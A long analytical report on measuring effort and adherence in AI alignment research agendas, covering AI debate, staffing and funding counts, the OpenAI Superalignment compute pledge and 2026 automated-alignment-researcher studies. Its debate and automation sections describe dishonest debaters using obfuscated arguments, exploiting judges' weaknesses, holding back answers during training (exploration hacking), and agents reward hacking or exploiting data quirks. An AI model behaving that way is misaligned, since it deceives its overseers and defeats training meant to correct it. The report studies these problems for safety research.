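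The absence of an amplified system by 2021 was therefore weak evidence against amplification, because so little of the work had tried to build one. It was not evidence for amplification either. Low adherence also does not answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, with which Ngo broadly agrees, that the proposal hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the assistants. By 2025 work on amplification had become fairly hard to trace. Among approaches that use AI to align AI, Arb Research has an entry for debate but none for amplification or recursive reward modelling.

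### Obfuscated arguments

Debate has a different history, because researchers did test its central idea and found a serious problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large software change. One AI system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value, and the coder traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. When the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library, the judge only has to check which version it runs, and nobody has to read the whole program.

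In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing. The debater takes a question that may be easy and splits it into subclaims that are very hard to check. At least one subclaim must be false, and both debaters may know this, but the honest one cannot tell which and so loses. Such obfuscated arguments had arisen naturally in experiments, which suggests that debaters would drift towards them without being especially cunning.

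The finding is evidence about the idea itself. Debate relies on the truth being easier to argue for, but a dishonest debater could defend a false answer with little effort, and refuting that defense would have taken more effort than an honest opponent could give. More staff or computing power would not have solved this problem.

One attempt to repair the idea, which Brown-Cohen and two colleagues published in 2024, drops recursion. An efficient honest debater can then always win, but the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. In the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece works, which gives up most of what made debate attractive.

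Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the recursion but gives the two sides different jobs. The prover splits its answer into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and claim that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. The older rules required the honest opponent to find the flaw in the argument, whereas this protocol requires the prover to find a flaw in the probabilities, and the estimator wins if neither side can find one. A coder therefore doesn't benefit when nobody can locate the flaw in its program, because the estimator can give the coder's subclaims low probabilities and the coder can't show which of them are unreasonable.

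Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the protocol, an honest prover can beat any estimator if the prover can split the problem into solvable subclaims in a stable way. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using comparable computing effort, even if the subclaims are obfuscated.

The protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not have a large effect on the conclusion. A typical unstable argument has 100 steps that all have to hold. If each step is 99 percent likely to be right and errors are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37 percent chance of being right. The protocol rejects even correct arguments if they are unstable, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones, and this makes it less useful but not less safe.

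The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found the mistake and repaired the proof in the July 2026 version, which uses the marginal probability of each subclaim instead. The two versions count as one output for coding.

The reply also narrowed the claim, much as the invented detector group did in its third year. Honest answers now win if someone can find a stable argument for them, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists further gaps. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a certain factor. A debater might also hold back its best answers so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking). Human judges make systematic mistakes that a debater could learn to exploit.

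### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

Most of the early experiments use reading comprehension, because showing a text to the debaters but not the judge is an easy way to create a gap in knowledge. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story, quoting from it to support their arguments. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Earlier experiments on the same collection of questions had found no benefit from short debates.

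Giving debaters a text the judge cannot see is a convenient stand-in for superior ability, but it is not the same thing. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did better on every kind of task than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the debaters could see something the judge could not. Results on other tasks were mixed.

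Those experiments concern judging, while the proposal is to use debate for training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the training studies. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained by playing against themselves. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a judge weaker than the debaters. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds less gaming of the reward under debate than under ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model replaces the human raters.

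The results on weak AI judges are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from them. The study of human judges found that people corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker AI models did not. Each participant in that study judged only one debate, so that one debate could not influence the judgement of the next. The two results may be compatible, since a judge that seldom changes its verdict might still give a useful reward on average. But if the human result holds up, it is a difficulty for debate as a training method, because training takes far more debates than people could judge.

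*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the separate worry that debaters who answer honestly and follow the rules can still produce a transcript that reveals information nobody wanted disclosed.

Nearly all of this work is core, since a different result would have changed how much confidence debate deserves. Ngo's remark that the next step never came is therefore too strong when applied to debate, although much of the work took place outside the company where the RLHF papers began. He grants that debate is the only approach to scalable oversight with substantive theoretical results, but says he has not tried to evaluate them and has so far seen nothing that strikes him as a significant insight. A paper can be core even if its results are unimportant, since their importance is a question about the idea's prospects.

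### Coding the debate entry for 2025

Arb Research's entry on debate gives a count of six outputs but names only five, few enough to code as a demonstration. The central idea, as UK AISI's *Research Agenda* describes it, is to train an AI system on a debate game in which the winning strategy is to give honest and accurate answers. The codes below come from a single reading of titles and published summaries. A real evaluation would need two coders who had read every output in full.

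- UK AISI's *Debate Sequence* is not counted. It is a series of posts, and counting a series alongside its own contents would count the same work twice.
- Prover-estimator debate is core, because it develops the game and proves when honesty wins.
- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, is core. It tests whether debates between AI systems help people to judge contested factual claims.
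- Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. This is supporting, because the details are hypothetical and often rely on future research.
- *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment*, by Sarabamoun, is unrelated. Several models discuss a question in order to reason better about it, and the study does not appear to test whether a weaker judge can pick out the honest side.

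Two of the four counted outputs are core, so adherence is 50 percent.

The safety case is the output coders would disagree about. Buhl and colleagues develop the idea in a sense, claiming that debate training can cap how often a model gives misaligned answers, provided the model doesn't deliberately hold back during training. They also identify what is missing, and UK AISI's summary of the paper lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. A coder who counted this as development would put adherence at 75 percent. Two coders who differed only on this output would have a kappa of 0.5, which means very little with four outputs.

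Which papers are on the list matters about as much as how they are coded. Arb Research files *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang, Huang and Li, under a neighbouring agenda. It would presumably be coded as core, and including it would raise the strict figure from 50 to 60 percent. An evaluator who drew up the list after seeing the codes could change the result by more than any honest disagreement between coders.

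Counting outputs also gives a short paper the same weight as a theorem that took a year. Suppose the two core outputs together took 30 person-months and the other two together took six. Adherence would be 83 percent by effort but 50 percent by count, and the effort figure is the right one to multiply by dose. Published papers rarely record how long they took, so an evaluator would have to ask the researchers.

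## Measuring dose in people, money and years

Adherence means little to a funder who doesn't know the total amount of work. Half of the debate outputs coded for 2025 developed or tested the central idea, but Arb Research gives no staffing figure for debate, so that half could be the work of three people or thirty. The funder also needs to know the dose, and staff time is the part of dose that people most often try to estimate. These estimates are rough, and an evaluator needs to know how people made them before relying on them.

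### Adding up the years

An agenda's cumulative dose of labour is the sum of its staffing over every year it has existed:

cumulative dose = FTE in year 1 + FTE in year 2 + … + FTE in the latest year

The result is in person-years. Part of a year counts in proportion, so four FTE for three months add one person-year.

Effective dose should also be calculated year by year, multiplying each year's staffing by that year's adherence before adding. Suppose two people spend five years working only on the central idea. The agenda then becomes fashionable and has twenty people for a year, only two of whom work on that idea. Its cumulative dose is 30 person-years and its effective dose is 12. An evaluator who coded only the latest year's papers would find adherence of 10 percent, apply it to all 30 person-years and get an effective dose of 3.

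### Thirty person-years in three shapes

An agenda receives 30 person-years from three researchers working for ten years, thirty researchers working for one year, or sixty students working for six months each. In the table, the students are assumed to work in consecutive groups of six over five years.

| | Three people, ten years | Thirty people, one year | Sixty students, six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
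| Cumulative dose (person-years) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| FTE at any one time | 3 | 30 | 6 |
| Years each person stays | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of the work done by the three busiest people | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| Person-years left if newcomers need three months to learn the agenda | 29.25 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Person-years left if they need six months | 28.5 | 15 | 0 |

Total FTE-years do not show intensity (how many FTE are at work at one time), continuity (how long the same people stay, and whether work ever stops) or concentration (how few people account for most of the work).

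The last two rows use invented learning times and assume that people contribute nothing while they learn, which is too harsh because students do produce results in their first months. Still, if an agenda takes half a year to understand, its person-years greatly overstate how much it gets from a series of six-month students.

Intensity helps most when people can work in parallel. Thirty people can try thirty variants of a deception detector in a year, but they can't do much with a series of questions in which each depends on the answer to the one before. Three people with ten years can work through such a series, but the agenda then depends on their abilities and blind spots. If they fail, an outsider can't easily tell whether the idea was wrong or whether someone else would have succeeded.

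Continuity is hard to judge when an agenda outlasts its team. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of Arb Research's survey, has an entry for OpenAI's Superalignment work, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, and gives it 10 to 50 FTEs. It also lists "OpenAI Superalignment Team" in its graveyard. A reader objected that, according to press coverage, OpenAI had dissolved the team and its central people had left. One of the compilers replied that another OpenAI team was continuing relevant work. Both may be right, so someone who tracked only the agenda would record unbroken effort and miss the change of people, after which newcomers had to learn what their predecessors knew.

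Part-time work also complicates FTE counts. In the survey's first edition, from 2023, Gavin, one of its compilers, estimates that EleutherAI, an open research group, had about 12 FTEs plus roughly 50 part-time volunteers working on interpretability. The volunteers would add 5 FTEs if each worked half a day a week, or 20 if each worked two days. The 2024 edition lists 6 FTEs for the same work and does not mention volunteers. The two entries don't show whether the group shrank by half in a year or the compilers stopped counting some of the people.

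An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by recording how many people worked on the agenda each year and how long each of them stayed. Recording only a total would lose this detail, and the total can be calculated from the yearly record when needed.

### Counting the whole field

In the best-known head count of the field, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and another 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he raised the figures to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

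McAleese listed the organisations he could find using web searches and an AI research tool. For each one, he looked at the team page on its website, LinkedIn and its published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. One version of the list has 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs, and another has 67 with 604. He then fitted a curve to the yearly totals, which gives growth of 21 percent a year in technical FTEs. Arb Research also thinks the field is growing at around 20 percent a year.

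If the field has grown by 21 percent a year to 600 FTEs, its cumulative dose is about 3,500 person-years, more than half of it from the last four years. A decade without a breakthrough therefore represents much less work than ten years at today's staffing would.

That calculation relies on the early years, which are the weakest part of the data. McAleese assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 technical safety FTEs from 2010 onwards. The model gives about 50 people for the entire field in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30 doing such work, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly.

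Assumptions about an organisation's past size hardly affect a count of its current staff, but they matter a great deal for cumulative dose. An organisation in its tenth year with ten FTE has delivered 100 person-years if its size was always the same, but 55 if it started with one person and added one each year.

Readers raised several other objections:

- **Who counts.** A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which is different from counting people who work on AI safety. Academics who do such work without using the label are missing, and so are many Chinese groups. McAleese accepted this point.
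- **Wrong sizes.** The same researcher put that center's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where the list has 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.
- **Duplicates.** Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, appears twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. A reader wondered whether the second row was meant to capture sprint participants. McAleese said it was simply a mistake.
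- **Overcounting.** A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the non-technical list credits with 25 FTEs, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

One reader noticed that McAleese always revises his figures for past years upwards. In 2022 he estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that to more than 100. The reader inferred that the current figure might also be too low, by 50 to 100 percent. This inference is weakened because part of the revision comes from the switch to constant staffing, not from newly discovered people. But the specific corrections to technical groups, apart from the duplicate, also mostly raise the count, so 600 is more likely to be too low than too high for the group it is meant to cover.

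Even if this count were perfect, it would not give the dose of a particular agenda, because organisations often work on several agendas at once and one of McAleese's three largest categories is "miscellaneous".

### Staffing bands for single agendas

Arb Research's survey does try to estimate staffing by agenda. These are four of its figures for 2025, with the previous year's for comparison:

| Agenda | What it attempts | FTEs, 2024 | FTEs, 2025 |
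|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people want | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how different minds come to learn the same concepts | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a neural network that predict when an unusual input will cause extreme behaviour | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | AI systems whose outputs provably meet a formal safety specification | 10–50 | 10–100 |

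Neither this survey nor McAleese's count seems to have a 2026 successor yet. Arb Research published the survey's 2025 edition in mid-December, so a 2026 edition may still come.

The bands are rough guesses, made as quickly as the rest of each entry, and the 2024 edition allowed only about half as much time. The 2025 entry on the company AE Studio, which had the invented titles, also had an invented critique with an obvious placeholder link. The compilers have since replaced the titles. These errors show that an entry could be published without anyone checking its basic facts, though they don't show that AE Studio's staffing figure of 15 FTEs is wrong.

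*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asked about 50 researchers to review the parts they knew best, and at least one of its staffing figures has been checked directly. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agency, commented on the review that his agenda's staffing range of 1–10 should be "2, averaged throughout 2024", and the compilers changed it. The original range included the correct figure, but its upper end was five times as high.

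McAleese's list offers another check, because a few small agendas are each based at one organization. He gives 2 FTEs to CORAL, the group behind the learning-theoretic agenda, and 4 to the Alignment Research Center, where the work on heuristic explanations began. Arb Research's estimates are similar, at 3 and 1–10 respectively. This agreement is only weak evidence that the counts are right, since both rely on much the same public information. The counts differ widely for guaranteed-safe AI. McAleese's only entry under "provably safe AI" is one FTE at ARIA, a British government funding agency, while Arb Research gives the agenda 10–100. ARIA pays researchers elsewhere to do the work, so a count by employer will miss them or list them under something else.

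The gap is largest for iterative alignment. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on it "in some sense", which is nearly McAleese's total for technical safety. McAleese counts 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Arb Research includes the post-training teams that turn raw language models into usable products at most of the large AI companies, while McAleese tries to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Whether post-training engineers contribute to the dose of an alignment agenda depends on how one defines the agenda, and counting them roughly doubles the estimated size of the field.

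The figures for iterative alignment also show that changes from year to year mean little. The 2023 and 2024 editions gave figures of about 1,000 and more than 1,000 FTEs. The 2025 edition gives half that without explanation, and there is no obvious reason to think the companies halved their post-training teams.

The bands shouldn't be added together either. Excluding iterative alignment, the lower ends of the bands in the 2025 edition sum to more than 1,100 FTEs, nearly twice McAleese's total. Some of the excess must be double counting, since the same people can appear under several agendas. For example, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same list of names and the same band of 30–60. An evaluator can use the bands to tell an agenda with a handful of people from one with a hundred, but not to calculate what share of the field works on it.

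Counting papers doesn't solve this problem. The survey grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, and Arb Research attributes the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field.

### A dose range for natural abstractions

The natural abstractions agenda is a good test case because it is small, fairly old and still active. It starts from the hypothesis that the world lends itself to certain summaries, so very different minds end up with similar concepts. If so, researchers might be able to find a concept such as deception inside an AI system and check how the system uses it.

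The 2024 and 2025 editions both list the agenda at 1–10 FTEs. In the 2023 edition, Gavin gives only a question mark for the staffing of the closely related work on causal abstractions. Assuming the agenda also had 1–10 FTEs in 2023, the three years total between 3 and 30 person-years.

However, the agenda is older than that. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, lists work based on natural abstractions at about 2 FTE, starting around August 2019. At a constant 2 FTE, work from then to the end of 2022 adds about 7 person-years.

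| Period | FTE | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 to December 2022 | about 2 | about 7 |
| 2023 (assumed) | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| 2024 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| 2025 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Total | | about 10–37 |

The first row assumes constant staffing, as McAleese did, which caused problems there too. If the work began with one person and grew steadily to two, the row's figure would fall to about 5, a small change compared with the width of the later bands. The 2022 line also seems to describe a narrower body of work than the later entries, so part of any apparent growth may come from a wider definition.

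The total depends on which single number replaces each band. The ordinary midpoint of 1–10 is 5.5, while the geometric mean, which suits a range spanning a factor of ten, is about 3.2. Over three years, that choice alone changes the total by about 7 person-years. The errors are also unlikely to cancel out over the years, because the same group of compilers gave the same band twice, and if it was too high in 2024, it was probably too high in 2025.

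The names in the entries are more informative. The 2024 edition names four people under natural abstractions and the 2025 edition names five. At least three of them, John Wentworth, David Lorell and Sam Eisenstat, also appear under other agendas in 2025. The lists may leave people out, but 2 to 5 FTEs looks more likely than 10. At that level, 2023 to 2025 contribute 6 to 15 person-years, and the total since 2019 is about 13 to 22. This estimate depends on a judgement about who works on what, which a colleague of the people named could easily correct.

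Uncertainty about adherence widens the range again in relative terms. If coders, like the pair in the worked example of kappa, could place the agenda's adherence only between 30 and 60 percent, the full range of 10–37 person-years would become an effective dose of 3–22 person-years.

A sevenfold range still answers some questions. Even 37 person-years is about 1 percent of the field's cumulative dose on McAleese's figures, and on Arb Research's figures it is less than a tenth of what iterative alignment receives in a single year. The claim that natural abstractions has had a massive effort is therefore wrong at either end of the range. The range can't show whether the agenda has had enough effort, because that also depends on how much effort the problem needs.

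### What grants and tax filings add

Money is better documented than working time. Several funders of alignment research publish the recipient, amount and date of their grants, usually with a line about the purpose. American charities file a public annual tax return, Form 990, which gives total spending, the number of employees, the pay of senior staff and a short account of the largest programmes.

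The great advantage of these records is that they were made at the time. A funder who looks back at a stalled agenda may remember the effort as larger or smaller than it was, depending on whose idea it was, but the amount of a 2021 grant was recorded in 2021. Tax returns also cover an organisation's early years, where McAleese's method relies on guesses. If an organisation spent a tenth as much in its first year as it does now, it probably had fewer staff then.

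Filings describe organisations, which rarely correspond one-to-one with agendas. In the 2023 edition, Redwood Research's budget of $5.3 million appears under two agendas, control evaluations and mechanistic anomaly detection. Both entries say that the figure is for the whole organisation, so adding up the column would count the money twice. Anthropic is a more extreme case, because the 2024 edition lists $4 billion of announced funding for it with "safety fraction unknown".

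That edition seems to be the last to attempt funding figures for each agenda, since Arb Research did not collate them in 2025. It covers publicly announced funding for 2023–4 and has no usable amount for many entries, including natural abstractions. Where it does give an amount, comparing that amount with staffing shows how much the records miss.

The learning-theoretic agenda had $123,000 and 3 FTEs. That is $41,000 per person if the money had to last one year, or about $20,000 if it had to last two. A footnote in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* partly explains the low funding. ARIA supports Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the agenda, for work on guaranteed-safe AI, so some of the money that sustains the learning-theoretic agenda is officially for another one. Assistance games, which study how an AI system can learn what people want while helping them, had at least 10 FTEs and announced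 funding of "more than $1,500". Cadenza Labs, a small group working on lie detection, had three FTEs and no funding, because its members were volunteers or self-funded.

In each of these cases, someone relying on grant records would greatly underestimate the dose. Grant records are also sparse for agendas whose researchers work at AI companies or universities, because a salary paid from a company's general budget is not recorded as a grant to an agenda.

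Converting money into labour also requires assuming what a person-year costs. The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work had $1.7 million. If that covered two years and a person-year cost between $100,000 and $300,000, it paid for roughly three to nine FTEs, which is barely narrower than the 1–10 band. Actual costs may vary more, since a student on a stipend costs much less than an engineer whom AI companies would like to hire. Part of a grant may also go to computing, rent or next year's reserve.

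Tax returns also have smaller limitations. Form 990 counts employees, not FTEs, so a charity with ten half-time researchers reports ten. The smallest charities file a shorter form or a very brief notice, so returns are less useful for measuring theoretical agendas with two or three people. Returns often become public a year or more after the spending.

A grant shows planned dose, the effort somebody meant to pay for, while a filing is closer to delivered dose, the effort that took place. If a group wins funding for four researchers but hires only two, the grant database still shows funding for four. An evaluator can find the shortfall by comparing the grant with the filing, which is probably the best use of money records in judging a stall.

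It is usually better to ask the people who did the work how many of them worked on the central idea. Altair's one-line correction was more precise than anything a grant database could have supplied. Respondents may have a stake in the answer, particularly if their agenda has stalled and a low figure would excuse it. Financial records can then serve as a check, for example by showing whether a group that reports never having more than two researchers was paying six salaries.

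## Measuring dose in computing power and AI labour

Two teams with the same payroll can receive very different doses if one of them can't get the chips for its experiments. The OpenRSI Index, a set of model-building tasks for AI research agents, includes sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A team with eight H100s would need 109 days for one run of the largest task, so it could try about three ideas a year, while a team with a thousand could try about one a day.

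Many alignment experiments are much smaller than this, and the learning-theoretic agenda hardly needs chips. Headcount fails as a measure of dose mainly for agendas that study behaviour only large models show. If a method is meant for supervising very capable systems, having more people try it on weak ones will not settle whether it works. Some of these agendas also need access to a company's unreleased models, which rented hardware can't replace.

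For such agendas, an evaluator should record computing power alongside person-years. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics chip running for one hour, but chips differ in speed. For the arithmetic most common in training, an H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so 3,000 A100-hours equal roughly 1,000 H100-hours. A record that leaves out the type of chip can easily be wrong by a factor of about three.

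### Neural networks before 2012

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is about ideas that succeed or fail because of the machines available when people try them. Its main example is deep neural networks. By the end of the 1980s researchers had backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a network, and convolutional networks, which suit images, but most of the field preferred other methods for much of the next two decades. Ordinary processors were slow at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that large networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, can do many of these at once.

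Hooker reports that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Also in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on two graphics cards for less than a week and entered it in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. It got 15 percent of the images wrong, against 26 percent for the runner-up.

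Someone assessing neural networks by person-years in 2005 would have found a great deal of effort over several decades and modest results, and might reasonably have given up on them. But much of that effort went into networks far too small to show how well the approach could work.

The precedent has limits. Besides better hardware, the 2012 network needed some newer training tricks and over a million labelled images, which nobody had collected in 1989. People also remember this example because the idea worked, while plenty of other ideas still failed once better machines arrived. An evaluator in 2005 could have used neural networks' earlier small-scale successes, such as reading handwritten digits on bank cheques, as evidence. An agenda that works on small models and improves with each increase in compute is more likely to be held back by hardware than one that has never worked at any size.

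### The Superalignment pledge

Eleven years after the ImageNet result, Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a very large dose of compute for alignment. He and Jan Leike set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They would lead a new team, Superalignment, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Their central idea was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step. Building it would require progress on scalable oversight and ways to check the result. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them.

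The planned dose was "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. That compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

Nobody seems to have settled how to count it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for *Fortune*, cites a source who said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Farrow and Marantz later reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. How large the shortfall was depends on the reading:

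| Reading of the pledge | Planned share in the first year | Delivered share (1–2%) as a fraction of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | 5–10% |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5% | 20–40% |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | about 100% |

On the last reading, nobody could have shown a shortfall before the fourth year, which began in July 2026. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the 1 to 2 percent is a share of the company's compute while the team existed. If the company's compute had doubled by then, the team was getting 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 amount.

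A planned dose is of little use to an evaluator unless it has a unit, a base and a schedule. For example, "a thousand H100s from January 2024 to June 2027" would be enough.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that the amount never came close to 20 percent. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped taking part in the team's work. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

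A researcher on the team told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If so, the 1 to 2 percent figure may overstate the dose, because the people who gave it may have been counting chips rather than computing speed.

These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and some may be among the four people in the *New Yorker* article. Tech Brew also gives the 1 to 2 percent figure, but took it from that article. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its allocation records.

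OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it said it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years and was upholding that commitment. It said the compute was always meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. It also disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. However, Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

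The 2023 announcement supports part of OpenAI's position. In it, OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new work as additional to making current products such as ChatGPT safe, so the pledge did not cover every kind of safety work.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. None of that 20 percent belongs in the dose of a research agenda, because running a monitor does not test an idea about how to align superintelligence. This holds even though monitoring may well prevent harm and a company could count the compute it uses as compute for AI safety.

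### What the closure can show

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The team had lasted a little over ten of its planned 48 months. If it had 25 people throughout, it received about 22 person-years of work, which would compare well with most of the agendas in Arb Research's survey. But ten months of compute at 1 to 2 percent is only about 1 to 9 percent of the planned four-year total, depending on whether the plan was for 20 percent or 5 percent a year.

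The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise superintelligence. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, could reach nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Under the coding rules for adherence, this is supporting work because it addresses something an automated alignment researcher might need, but a different result would not have shown that such a researcher was impossible. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

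The closure is therefore almost no evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, because nobody had built an automated researcher and watched it fail. The shortfall isn't evidence for the idea either, since the full 20 percent might also have produced nothing, particularly with the models of 2023. The closure is better evidence about the plan, which depended on a company with products to sell setting aside much of its compute, its scarcest resource, for years. A funder considering a similar plan should ask who can take the compute away.

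### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested the idea more seriously, with better models, on the problem from the Superalignment paper. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model could do with correct labels. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97 percent. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

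The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, recovering 94 percent of the gap, and less well on coding, recovering 47 percent. But a trial of one of their leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) attributes this partly to the simplicity of the trial and partly to the agents' tendency to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

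A larger study from Anthropic's Fellows Program followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

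Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

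Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking and 82 percent for deception, but only 26 percent for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting chips, and the researchers cost $150 an hour. The main runs took at most 2,400 agent-hours and cost under $10,000, while the researchers took at most 224 hours and cost at most about $34,000.

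Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The check on general abilities was also loose. The method that closed 96 percent of the reward-hacking gap lowered the score on a mathematics test by 10 points but still passed because the drop was within the margin of error.

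The study came closest to Superalignment's idea in an early experiment where a model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

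### Tasks where agents have done badly

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with something new. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent when adjusted for how much its technique slowed training. Epoch AI's full report puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 2 percent, and Owen and Bye conclude that its technique did not improve performance.

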